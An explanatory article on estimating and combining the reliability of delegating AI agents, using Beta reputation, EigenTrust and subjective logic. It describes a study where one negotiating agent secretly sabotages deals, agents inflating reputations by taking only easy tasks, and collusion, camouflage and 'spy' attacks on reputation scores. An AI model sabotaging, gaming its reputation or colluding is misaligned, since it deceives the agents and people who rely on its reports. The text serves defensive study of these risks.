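# Combining the track records of several AI agents and detecting contradictions between their reports

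## Track records, reports and delegation graphs

An AI *agent* is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks and reports results. Agents now delegate parts of their work to other agents, and the delegating agent must decide how much to rely on the results. Online marketplaces faced this problem first. eBay buyers could not inspect sellers, so the site collected ratings after each sale and showed everyone the seller's running score. File-sharing networks adopted the idea, and a literature on *trust and reputation systems* developed around it, in which "agent" means any participant in a network, human or program. Its methods estimate a participant's reliability from past conduct, account for much of the evidence being secondhand, and combine several observers' opinions into one score. Language-model agents complicate the problem because their reports are often statements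 of fact that can contradict one another, and because agents with different names may run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

Suppose a lead agent has to find a company's revenue for the past year, and it asks three other agents, A, B and C. The lead agent has worked with A on twenty earlier tasks, and eighteen went well. It has never worked with B or C and knows them only because A recommended them after using each once, successfully. A answers 412 million dollars, while B and C both answer 386 million.

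Each answer is a *report*, a claim that one agent passes to another, such as a fact found or a task declared done. A *delegation graph* shows which agent hands tasks to which. Here it is small, with arrows from the lead agent to A, B and C. If B passes the search on to a fourth agent, the graph gains an arrow that the lead agent may never see. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the agents' reports. In this example it would be the figure in the company's audited accounts. The lead agent doesn't have that figure, but it does have a *track record* for A, the counts of A's past successes and failures on tasks whose outcome somebody checked.

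The case raises three questions. The first is how much of the lead agent's trust in A carries over to B and C. The second is whether the two figures conflict. They contradict each other only if they concern the same company, period and measure and cannot both be true, and one of them might leave out a subsidiary or follow a different financial year. The third is how much more credible 386 million is because two agents reported it, which depends on whether B and C searched separately or copied the same web page.

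### Workers and recommenders

Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, uses an example about car repair to explain how trust passes from one party to another. Alice needs a mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends Eric. Bob has *functional trust* in Eric, which is trust that an agent will do a given task well. Alice has *referral trust* in Bob, which is trust in an agent's recommendations of other agents and doesn't require her to believe that Bob can repair cars himself. Jøsang requires the last link in a chain of any length to be functional trust and every earlier link to be referral trust. All the links must also concern the same task. If Alice trusts Bob to mind her child and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, that gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with either task. Alice's derived trust in Eric also can't be stronger than Bob's trust in him. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey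 on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, likewise list as general features of online trust that it depends on context and that some of it is lost as it passes between people.

The lead agent's twenty tasks with A are evidence of functional trust. They show that A can look things up, but not whether A can tell a careful colleague from a careless one. Finding a number in a set of accounts is a different skill from noticing that someone else took the number from the wrong column. A may also have accepted B's single piece of work without checking it, in which case A's report of "success" only repeats B's own.

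Direct measurements of language-model agents as recommenders are hard to find, but *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close by measuring how well agents score one another. Scoring a counterpart is not quite the same as recommending one, but both require the same kind of assessment. Five agents negotiated a package of terms in twenty successive games and scored one another after each game. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had secret instructions to prevent any deal. When agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast chose their own criteria and had no advice on using the scores, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in 75 per cent of assessments. With a fixed rubric, the same model did so in at least 95 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Flash did better with its own criteria, at about 98 per cent, than with the rubric, at 74 to 77 per cent.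 The same model can therefore be a good or a middling judge of its counterparts, depending on the method it uses. The Grok agents' more accurate scoring did not improve their negotiating. They reached a deal in 41 per cent of games with the rubric and 46.5 per cent without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

The remedy is to keep a second record for A, which counts how its recommendations turned out. Until that record exists, the lead agent can give A's word less weight than its own experience. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) counts a peer's testimony as a fraction of a first-hand observation, so that it can shift an agent's own evidence without outweighing it. Jøsang adds that a recommender should pass on only first-hand experience, because opinions built on other opinions lead to double counting, where one piece of evidence arrives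 by several routes and is counted more than once.

The lead agent needs much less referral trust in A if A sends a verified log of B's work than if A sends its opinion that B is good. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, point out that if a program has verified the outcome of a task, the record carries the same weight whichever agent forwards it. A could still withhold records of B's failures, so the lead agent still has to trust A to some extent.

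### From counts to an estimate

A track record is a pair of counts, and the lead agent needs a probability. The usual rule comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. For r successes and s failures,

estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The rule above follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the agent's unknown chance of success on the next task, with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence. For a given p, a particular sequence of r successes and s failures has probability pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives a Beta distribution over p with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, whose mean is the rule's estimate. The rule is equivalent to starting every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. In Jøsang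 and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

A's eighteen successes and two failures give 19/22, or 0.864. B and C each have one success and no failures, which gives 2/3, or 0.667. A plain percentage would have ranked B and C above A, at 100 per cent against 90.

| Successes / failures | Beta estimate | Range holding 95% of the probability | Estimate after one more failure |
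|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.500 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.333 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.667 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 0.500 |
| 199 / 99 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.664 |
| 18 / 2 | 0.864 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.826 |

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An agent with 199 successes and 99 failures has the same score as B, 0.667, but it almost certainly fails about a third of the time, while B could be excellent or hopeless. One more failure would lower B's score to 0.5 but barely change the other agent's. The chance that B's true success rate is below a half is one in four, compared with about one in nine thousand for A. An agent that passes on only the score therefore leaves out information the next agent needs to weigh it.

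Sarker and colleagues used the same rule, with older games counting for less, as a third way for their negotiators to score one another. The language model recorded good and bad conduct, and a program calculated trust from a starting value of 0.5. In their main setting, the saboteur ranked lowest in roughly 90 to 95 per cent of assessments, and the method was the most consistent across the two models. But the agents recorded far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by everyone else. Honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value.

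The estimates also give a probability for each of the disputed revenue figures. They are 0.864 for A and 0.667 each for B and C, ignoring the fact that the evidence on B and C is second-hand. The calculation assumes that one of the two figures is right, that neither was more likely beforehand, and that the agents err independently. The case where A is right and the others are wrong then has weight 0.864 × 0.333 × 0.333, about 0.096, and the opposite case has weight 0.136 × 0.667 × 0.667, about 0.061. A's figure of 412 million therefore has a probability of 61 per cent. If C merely copied B, the two count as one witness and the probability of A's figure rises to 76 per cent. If a fourth agent with B's short record independently reported 386 million, that figure would become the more likely one, at 56 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on *error correlation*, the degree to which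 agents are wrong on the same questions, which the individual track records don't show.

### Permission and reliability

Combining track records concerns reliability, the chance that what an agent reports is correct. In computer security, trust can also mean permission. Jøsang notes that "trust management" first meant access control, which is deciding which outsiders may use a resource, based on certificates that can form a chain. A lecture slide in Jøsang (2009) condenses this sense to "Trusted user = authorized user". Permission passes from agent to agent, as recommendations do, and is easy to confuse with reliability. But an agent with a valid credential for the company's accounting database can still misread the table, while one with no credentials can take the right figure from a public filing.

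Reliability does affect what an agent is permitted to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes graduated authority, under which agents with low reputations face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with high reputations work with minimal intervention. But a reliability estimate alone does not determine what to do. Jøsang gives the example of a frayed rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, though the rope is no stronger. Similarly, an estimate of 0.864 for A might be high enough for a background note but far too low for a payment. Sarker and colleagues found that their agents identified the saboteur, but that having the scores did not by itself significantly increase the number of deals. Gains of up to 23 percentage points came only when the agents also had explicit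 instructions on how to use the scores in proposals and votes.

### How a good record misleads

The Beta rule assumes that past tasks and the next task are draws from one process with a fixed chance of success. The usual ways a track record can mislead all violate this assumption.

The agent behind the name may have changed. Xia and Wang describe an agent as a combination of a base model, a scaffold (the program around the model that plans its steps) and a set of tools. An operator can replace any of these and keep the name, in which case A's eighteen successes belong to a combination that no longer exists. Jøsang and Ismail's method for handling changes in human traders' behaviour also applies here. It multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. If an agent succeeds 25 times and then, after a bad update, fails five times in a row, the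 plain rule still gives it 0.81, while a forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers the estimate to 0.56. However, with that factor the weighted count never exceeds ten outcomes, so even an unbroken run of successes cannot raise the estimate above 0.92. Forgetting also needs a few failures before it has any effect. If the record stored the model version with each outcome, the lead agent could restart the count when the version changed, provided the operator disclosed the change.

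The next task may differ in kind from those in an agent's track record. Xia and Wang analysed published results for fourteen agents on AppWorld, a benchmark that uses a program to check the outcomes of tasks in everyday apps. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o. One was best at phone tasks, another at payments through Venmo, and a third at Spotify. Sending every task to the best agent overall gave a success rate of 48.8 per cent, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 54.2 per cent. Some of this modest gain may be luck, because Xia and Wang picked the best agents and measured the gain on the same 168 tasks. The gain nearly disappeared on a harder set of tasks.

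Separate records for each kind of task contain few results, so an estimator may also count successes at related tasks. Xia and Wang's estimator gives each related success a weight β and divides the sum by the total weight. An agent with n perfect note-taking tasks and no phone tasks therefore gets a phone estimate of βn/βn, which is 1 for any β and n, so one easy success is enough for a perfect phone score. As a result, the router sent phone tasks to an agent with no competence in them, and the shortfall against the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ignoring related successes for agents with no direct record on the task removed the loss. The Beta rule's two imaginary outcomes would also have reduced the inflation. At β = 0.1, one related success raises a newcomer's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.524, though 24 of them raise it to 0.77. *Intelligent AI Delegation*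 notes that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of credentials for particular contexts.

Good behaviour may also last only until the stakes rise. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from praising each other, and the sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious. The mutual praise was collusion, which one person could also have managed alone with several accounts, known as Sybil identities. The ratings from honest sales are harder to deal with because they were true. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If A's twenty tasks were small jobs that each deserve a tenth of the normal weight, the estimate of A's reliability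 on a large job drops from 0.864 to 0.70. Weighting makes the fraud harder, since the fraudster must first behave well in sizeable transactions. It cannot show how A will act when far more is at stake than before, because A's record contains no such case.

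## EigenTrust: trust scores from a graph of ratings

The lead agent could estimate A's reliability because it had worked with A twenty times. In a large open network most pairs of participants have never dealt with each other, so they have to rely on what others have recorded.

Peer-to-peer file-sharing networks such as Gnutella were in this position in the early 2000s. Each *peer*, a user's computer, downloaded files directly from other peers, and no central server vouched for any of them. Malicious peers answered almost any search with decoy files that did not work or differed from the original. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method meant to reduce the number of these inauthentic files by identifying bad peers instead of bad files, because a malicious peer can produce an unlimited supply of new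 files. The method had to work without a central authority or real names, give no advantage to a peer that came back under a new name, and withstand groups of conspiring peers. EigenTrust is still a common benchmark for later methods, according to Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024).

### From ratings to scores

Each peer starts by scoring the peers from which it has downloaded files. Peer i's local score for peer j is

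sᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads.

Peer i then replaces its negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

Every peer now has one unit of trust to divide among the others. Without this normalisation, a malicious peer could give an accomplice a score of a million. Kamvar and colleagues also chose it because the scores then add up to 1 in every later round, which avoids the extra computation of rescaling them in a large network.

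Peer i can judge a peer k it has never used by asking the peers it knows and weighting each answer by its trust in the peer that gives it, so that tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ. If C is the matrix of all the c values, with one row for each rater, this calculation multiplies peer i's own ratings by Cᵀ, which is C with its rows and columns swapped. A second multiplication brings in the opinions of the peers that those peers know, and so on. If the ratings connect the whole network and do not run in a fixed cycle, repeated multiplication leads to the same list of scores whichever peer starts. This list is an *eigenvector* of Cᵀ, which here means that multiplying it by Cᵀ again leaves it unchanged.

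The algorithm also needs a few *pre-trusted peers*, which the network's designers believe to be honest. With them, each round becomes

t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap,

where t is the list of scores, p divides one unit of trust equally among the pre-trusted peers, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. A peer that has no positive ratings to give assigns its whole unit to the pre-trusted peers.

The formula describes a random walk. The walker usually picks the next peer in proportion to the current peer's ratings, but it jumps to a pre-trusted peer instead with probability *a*. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses a similar walk along links. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) classes both as *flow models*, in which a rating counts for more when the rater's own score is high.

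The peers can calculate the scores without a central computer. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. To prevent cheating, several other peers calculate each peer's score and resolve disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a collective with over 40 per cent of the network could influence this vote.

### A worked example with four peers

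Suppose peers 1 and 2 are honest, while peers 3 and 4 rate only each other. Peer 1 has received nine good files and one bad one from peer 2, three good and one bad from peer 3, and five bad ones from peer 4. Its local scores for them are 8, 2 and −5, which normalise to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Peer 2 has a positive score only for peer 1, so that score normalises to 1. Peers 3 and 4 also give each other a normalised score of 1.

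All four peers start with a score of 0.25. Without pre-trusted peers, peer 3 receives 0.2 × 0.25 from peer 1 and 1 × 0.25 from peer 4 in the first round, for a total of 0.30. If peer 1 is pre-trusted, with a = 0.2, peer 3 gets 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and peer 1 gets 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.40.

| Round | Peers 1 and 2, no pre-trusted peer | Peers 3 and 4, no pre-trusted peer | Peers 1 and 2, peer 1 pre-trusted | Peers 3 and 4, peer 1 pre-trusted |
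|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.22, 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.37, 0.26 | 0.21, 0.16 |
| Limit | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.26 | 0.18, 0.15 |

Without a pre-trusted peer, the closed pair of peers 3 and 4 ends up with all the trust, because peer 1's mildly favourable rating of peer 3 lets the walker in and no rating leads out. The jumps to peer 1 let the walker leave, but the pair still holds 33 per cent of the trust in the limit. If peer 3 had rated peer 1 instead of peer 4, peer 3 would have had only 9 per cent and peer 4 nothing. Mutual praise raises the pair's share because the same trust counts again each time it passes between them.

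The constant a limits this effect. A closed group's share equals the trust it receives from outsiders' ratings in each round, multiplied by (1 − a)/a, which is 4 when a is 0.2. The pair's share rises to 51 per cent if a is 0.1 and falls to 12.5 per cent if a is 0.5. But a higher a makes the scores depend more on the choice of pre-trusted peers and less on the peers' ratings of each other. If peer 1 had never given peer 3 a positive score, the pair's share would fall to zero for any a above zero.

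### The attacks in simulation

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks of about a hundred peers. Most experiments had 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and a varying number of malicious ones. Good peers sent an inauthentic file by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers and answered many of the most popular queries. Kamvar and colleagues compared EigenTrust with a network in which peers picked at random among those offering a file.

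With EigenTrust, a peer chose its source with probability proportional to the trust scores, except that 10 per cent of choices went to peers with a score of zero. Always choosing the peer with the highest score would have prevented newcomers from being chosen. It also overloaded that peer. When this was tried with twenty good peers, one was on course to supply nearly every file it could.

In the simplest attack, lone malicious peers always sent bad files and gave good ratings to others that did the same. With EigenTrust, about 10 per cent of downloads were inauthentic. The result was almost the same when malicious peers formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. When these peers made up 40 per cent of the network, about 87 per cent of downloads were inauthentic under random choice and about 10 per cent under EigenTrust. The ring gained little because, as in the four-peer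 example, peers that send only bad files earn no positive score from honest peers, so almost no trust enters the ring. Without pre-trusted peers, however, the ring greatly raised its members' scores.

Malicious peers were more effective when they sent authentic files some of the time to earn positive ratings. In a network with 53 good peers, 20 malicious ones did the most damage when half their files were authentic, and 28 per cent of all downloads were then inauthentic. Kamvar and colleagues point out that this strategy has a drawback for attackers who want to keep good files off the network, because they have to supply good files themselves. In one run, attackers who sent authentic files 30 per cent of the time supplied 1,850 of them to spread 5,000 bad ones.

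The last of the four main attacks used two groups of peers. Spies sent only authentic files, earned trust from honest peers and passed all of it to accomplices that sent only bad files. To cause about 5,000 inauthentic downloads, the attackers had to make 400 to 500 authentic uploads, compared with more than 1,000 under camouflage. EigenTrust still did better than random choice, but Kamvar and colleagues expected attackers to prefer this strategy. Their results do not isolate the effect of the spies, because forty malicious peers with no spies caused almost as many inauthentic downloads.

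*New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, 2007) gives a clearer comparison. It used the same simulator with 100 good peers and 5 pre-trusted ones, and good peers sent bad files 2 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of inauthentic downloads under EigenTrust.

| Malicious peers and spies | Lone peers | Ring | Camouflage | Spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
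| 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 |
| 25% | 7 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 10 | 22 | 56 |
| 70% | 14 | 15.5 | 25 | 60 |

EigenTrust therefore protects well against peers that openly misbehave, even when they outnumber the honest ones, but much less well against a small group in which some members behave perfectly and vouch for the rest.

Kamvar and colleagues discuss two further attacks without simulating them. In the first, one party might create thousands of identities, each of which sends a single bad file and disappears. These identities would dominate the pool of peers with zero scores, which receives a tenth of the traffic, and would crowd out honest newcomers. They propose making identities harder to create, for instance by requiring a puzzle that computers cannot solve. In the second attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and clean files the rest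 of the time. It gains 98 points per hundred downloads, more than an honest peer that makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address this attack, but they considered it a minor problem because users mostly traded music and video, not programs. When an AI agent handles payments or runs code, however, one bad result in a hundred may do more harm than the other ninety-nine do good.

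### Lost evidence

The first loss of information comes from subtracting bad transactions from good ones. *EigenTrust++* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compares a peer with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad transactions, one with 100 good and 80 bad, and one with 20 good and none bad. All three have a local score of 20, whereas the Beta rule would give them 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95. This helps malicious peers that camouflage themselves by sending some good files, because a peer whose files are good 60 per cent of the time can reach any local score by sending enough of them.

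Normalisation then removes the scale of the remaining scores. In an example from Simone and colleagues, Alice rates three sellers, Bob, Charlie and David, a thousand times each. In the first scenario, Bob has 1 positive rating and Charlie has 9, with the rest neutral, while David has 900 negative and 100 neutral. In the second, Bob has 100 positive ratings and Charlie has 900, with the rest neutral, while David has 200 positive, 200 negative and 600 neutral. The normalised scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0 in both scenarios. Kamvar and colleagues recognised that two peers with equal scores might both be very reputable or both mediocre, but accepted this in exchange for a simple calculation that needs no rescaling.

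In the revenue example, suppose the lead agent is the only pre-trusted peer, a is 0.2, and B and C have rated nobody. A then scores 0.33, and B and C score 0.13 each because A has had one success with each of them. A hundred successes with each would give the same scores. But if A had also had one success with each of ten other agents, B's score would fall to 0.02 with no change in B's own record. B's score is a share of the trust A passes on, not an estimate of the chance that B's figure is right. The scores can therefore be used to rank agents in a pool, but not to decide whether the best of them is good enough for a payment.

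Fan and colleagues replace the subtraction with the fraction of transactions that were satisfactory. This distinguishes their three peers, but a percentage doesn't show how many transactions it is based on. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) notes that flow models such as EigenTrust cannot express how uncertain their information is, whereas subjective logic represents that uncertainty explicitly.

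Setting negative scores to zero also loses information, because a peer that has sent 900 bad files then looks the same as one nobody has tried. Kamvar and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their method, but the random walk needs probabilities, which cannot be negative. Giving strangers and known offenders the same score also has some benefit, since an offender gains nothing by returning under a new name. However, the network loses the warnings it could have drawn from past bad downloads. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer could combine the global scores with its own local ones. This could help it avoid sources that had sent it bad files, but it still wouldn't warn other peers.

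### Good uploaders as judges

EigenTrust gives more weight to the ratings of peers that send good files. Kamvar and colleagues argue that peers that are honest about their files are also likely to be honest in their ratings. In Jøsang's terms, they derive referral trust from functional trust. Attackers can exploit this step, as the spies do.

The assumption can also fail without a conspiracy. Fan and colleagues repeated the simulations with good peers that sent good files but sometimes rated others dishonestly, for example out of jealousy. When all their ratings were honest, the results closely matched the originals. When 40 per cent of their ratings were dishonest and malicious peers made up 10 to 30 per cent of the network, EigenTrust produced more inauthentic downloads than choosing peers at random. This is the most damaging result for the design, though 40 per cent is a high rate of false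 ratings for otherwise honest participants. An agent can also give false ratings without malice if it accepts work unchecked, as A may have done with B's.

One remedy, proposed by Fan and colleagues, is for each peer to give more weight to raters whose scores for the same third parties are similar to its own. In their simulations this greatly reduced inauthentic downloads from camouflage and spies. The comparison needs third parties that both peers have rated, and these may be scarce in a sparse network. A careful spy could also rate everyone else accurately and lie only about its accomplices.

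Donato and colleagues use the negative ratings that EigenTrust discards. A peer's *badness* is the sum of the negative ratings it has received, each weighted by the rater's EigenTrust score. Its *dishonesty* is the sum of the badness of the peers it has vouched for. Spies have no badness because their files are good, but their dishonesty is high. Adding both measures cut inauthentic downloads under the spy attack from 60 to 2 per cent when malicious peers and spies made up 70 per cent of the total. The method also worked when malicious peers tried to disguise themselves by giving good ratings to honest ones. It can penalise honest peers, since they sometimes send bad files, but careful choice of thresholds kept such errors below 3 per cent. The result depends on the quality of the negative ratings, and Donato and colleagues left collusion to discredit honest peers for later work.

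### The choice of pre-trusted peers

Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential because they guarantee that the scores converge and break up malicious collectives. They suggest choosing the designers and first users of a network, who have little motive to destroy what they built. They also say the group should be very small, to reduce the risk of including a member of a malicious collective. They did not study how best to choose the group.

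Pre-trusting the wrong peer can badly distort the scores. If the designers in the four-peer example had pre-trusted peer 3 instead of peer 1, the closed pair would hold all the trust, even with a = 0.2. If they had pre-trusted both peer 1 and peer 3, the pair would hold 66 per cent. The formula cannot correct the error, because p stays the same however many bad files peer 3 sends.

Even an honest choice of pre-trusted peers favours some peers over others. A walk that keeps restarting at the same few peers rarely reaches a group that has few connections to them, however good its members are. In *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012) found EigenTrust vulnerable both to this kind of community structure and to a targeted attack. Cotronei and colleagues consider it a major drawback that the algorithm rewards pre-trusted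 agents and penalises the rest. The effect was moderate in the original simulations, where pre-trusted peers had above-average scores but rarely the highest. Some unequal treatment is hard to avoid, because theorists have shown that a useful score cannot be immune to fake identities if it treats all identities alike.

Developers who apply the algorithm to AI agents also have to choose the pre-trusted peers. *When the paper is wrong* (mdproctor, 2026), a developer's blog post about adding EigenTrust to a network of agents, lists this choice among three questions to settle before writing any code. An agent that wants scores for its own use could pre-trust only itself, as in the revenue example. Its scores would then start from work it had checked, but they would be little help in judging agents far from any it had used. A shared registry can't do this, because each user would need different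 scores, so whoever runs it has to decide whose judgement to trust at the start.

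## Subjective logic: passing on uncertainty without counting evidence twice

EigenTrust discards information about how much evidence lies behind a score. *Subjective logic*, which Audun Jøsang developed, keeps that information by attaching a measure of uncertainty to every judgement and updating it as judgements pass between agents. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) applies the method to labels from annotators who differ in reliability and confidence.

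### Opinions and evidence

An *opinion* about a proposition, such as "B's next answer will be correct", consists of three numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With p observations in favour of the proposition and n against it, the opinion is

(b, d, u) = (p, n, 2) / (p + n + 2).

The conversion also works backwards, with p = 2b/u and n = 2d/u. A's eighteen successes and two failures give (0.818, 0.091, 0.091), while B's single success gives (0.333, 0, 0.667). An agent without a record has the opinion (0, 0, 1).

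The single probability is b + au, the belief plus part of the uncertainty, where a is the *base rate*, the probability of the proposition before any evidence. If a is ½, this gives the same estimate as the Beta rule. B and the agent with 199 successes and 99 failures therefore still share the probability 0.667, but their uncertainties are 0.667 and 0.007. A question with several possible answers has one belief for each answer, and a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution (Jøsang, 2016, *Subjective Logic*).

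In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone derive the formula from a few assumptions. Belief and disbelief must be in the same ratio as the evidence for and against, and belief, disbelief and uncertainty must add up to 1. Uncertainty must be 1 without evidence and approach 0 as evidence accumulates. These conditions lead to (p, n, c)/(p + n + c), where p and n are the amounts of evidence for and against, and c is a positive constant. Setting c to 2 matches the uniform prior, and a larger value requires more evidence for the same confidence.

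### Discounting and fusion

*Discounting* weakens a second-hand report according to how far its bearer is trusted. If Alice's opinion of Bob as a recommender is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and Bob's opinion of a proposition is (b₂, d₂, u₂), Jøsang's rule gives Alice the opinion

(b₁b₂, b₁d₂, d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂).

Her disbelief in Bob and her uncertainty about him both become uncertainty about the proposition. The rule assumes that a bad adviser is uninformative, not that the opposite of his advice is true. In another version of subjective logic, disbelief in an adviser who disbelieves a claim produces belief in the claim. The version that Vasilakes and colleagues use replaces b₁ with the probability b₁ + au₁, so that an unknown adviser's report still has some weight.

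Suppose the lead agent has checked four of A's recommendations and three turned out well. Its opinion of A as a recommender is then (0.5, 0.167, 0.333). Discounting A's opinion of B gives (0.167, 0, 0.833), or a probability of 0.583, compared with 0.667 if the lead agent had seen B's success itself. If it had never checked A's recommendations, its opinion of A would be (0, 0, 1), and Jøsang's rule would give A's opinion of B no weight.

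*Fusion* combines several opinions on the same question into one. For two opinions, the rule is

(b₁u₂ + b₂u₁, d₁u₂ + d₂u₁, u₁u₂) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

This is the same as converting both opinions to evidence counts, adding the counts and converting back. It assumes that the evidence is independent, which Škorić and colleagues define as meaning that learning one observation does not change the probability of the other. Two readings from one sensor can therefore be independent, but reports from two agents that read the same page are not.

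Vasilakes and colleagues tested fusion on simulated labels from ten annotators. The fused opinions came closer to the true distribution of labels than majority voting or averaged votes did. However, the simulation generated each annotator's errors separately, so the test is weak evidence of how fusion performs when annotators make the same mistakes.

Fusion also lowers uncertainty when the reports disagree. Ten observations in favour and ten against give (0.455, 0.455, 0.091), so low uncertainty doesn't mean agreement, and detecting contradictions requires a separate measure of conflict. An opinion with no uncertainty corresponds to infinite evidence, so it overrides any opinion with some uncertainty. If two agents claim complete certainty, the formula divides zero by zero. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) gives Jøsang's special rule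 for this case, which needs a relative weight for the two agents.

### Two reports from one adviser

In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests on Monday whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, and runs independent tests on Tuesday. Alice's opinion of his recommendations is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). She can discount each of his opinions and then fuse them, or fuse them first and discount the result.

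| Opinion about chocolate | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Equivalent evidence, for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Bob on Monday | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 6.0 / 12.0 |
| Bob on Tuesday | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 3.3 / 1.3 |
| Monday, discounted | (0.18, 0.36, 0.46) | 0.8 / 1.6 |
| Tuesday, discounted | (0.30, 0.12, 0.58) | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| Alice, discounting before fusing | (0.314, 0.341, 0.345) | 1.8 / 2.0 |
| Bob's two opinions fused | (0.378, 0.541, 0.081) | 9.3 / 13.3 |
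| Alice, fusing before discounting | (0.227, 0.324, 0.449) | 1.0 / 1.4 |

The two results should agree because Alice has the same information in both cases. Discounting first leaves her with the equivalent of 3.8 observations instead of 2.5.

That result is too confident because it uses Alice's opinion of Bob twice, as if she had separate evidence about two advisers. Her disbelief and uncertainty about Bob total 0.4, and they concern the same question, whether his recommendations are any good. If they are not, both reports are worthless. Under Jøsang's discounting rule, her uncertainty should therefore never fall below 0.4, however many tests Bob runs. Fusing the reports before discounting them respects this limit. If Bob sent ten independent reports like Tuesday's, her uncertainty would be 0.42 if she fused them first, but 0.12 if she discounted each one before fusing.

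This counts Alice's experience of Bob twice, because Jøsang's rule mixes that experience into each discounted opinion. Suppose she has had eight good experiences with his advice and no bad ones, and he has 10,000 observations in favour of a claim. The discounted opinion is equivalent to about eight observations, a number that comes from her record of Bob rather than his research. If he sends a second batch of 10,000 and she discounts it separately, fusing the two opinions gives her the equivalent of about sixteen observations, although she still has only eight experiences of Bob.

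### Shared edges and loops

The same error occurs in a network when two routes share an edge. Škorić and colleagues use a network in which agent 1 knows agent 2, and agent 2 knows agent 3. Agent 3 knows agents 4 and 5, who both know agent 6. Agent 6 knows agent 7, the only one with evidence about proposition P. If we compute each route from agent 1 to agent 6 separately and then fuse the results, we use the edges 1→2 and 2→3 twice.

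Jøsang's remedy is to put the formula in *canonical form*, in which every edge appears only once. Here that means fusing the two routes between agents 3 and 6 before discounting through the edges they share:

1→2 ⊗ 2→3 ⊗ (3→4 ⊗ 4→6 ⊕ 3→5 ⊗ 5→6) ⊗ 6→7 ⊗ 7→P,

where ⊗ stands for discounting and ⊕ for fusion. In the chocolate example, canonical form likewise requires Alice to fuse before discounting.

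If agent 4 also knows agent 5, no canonical form exists. The new route 3→4→5→6 shares its first edge with one of the old routes and its last edge with the other. Factoring out either shared edge leaves the other in the formula twice. The remedy is to drop an edge, such as 4→5, which also discards whatever agent 4 knew about agent 5.

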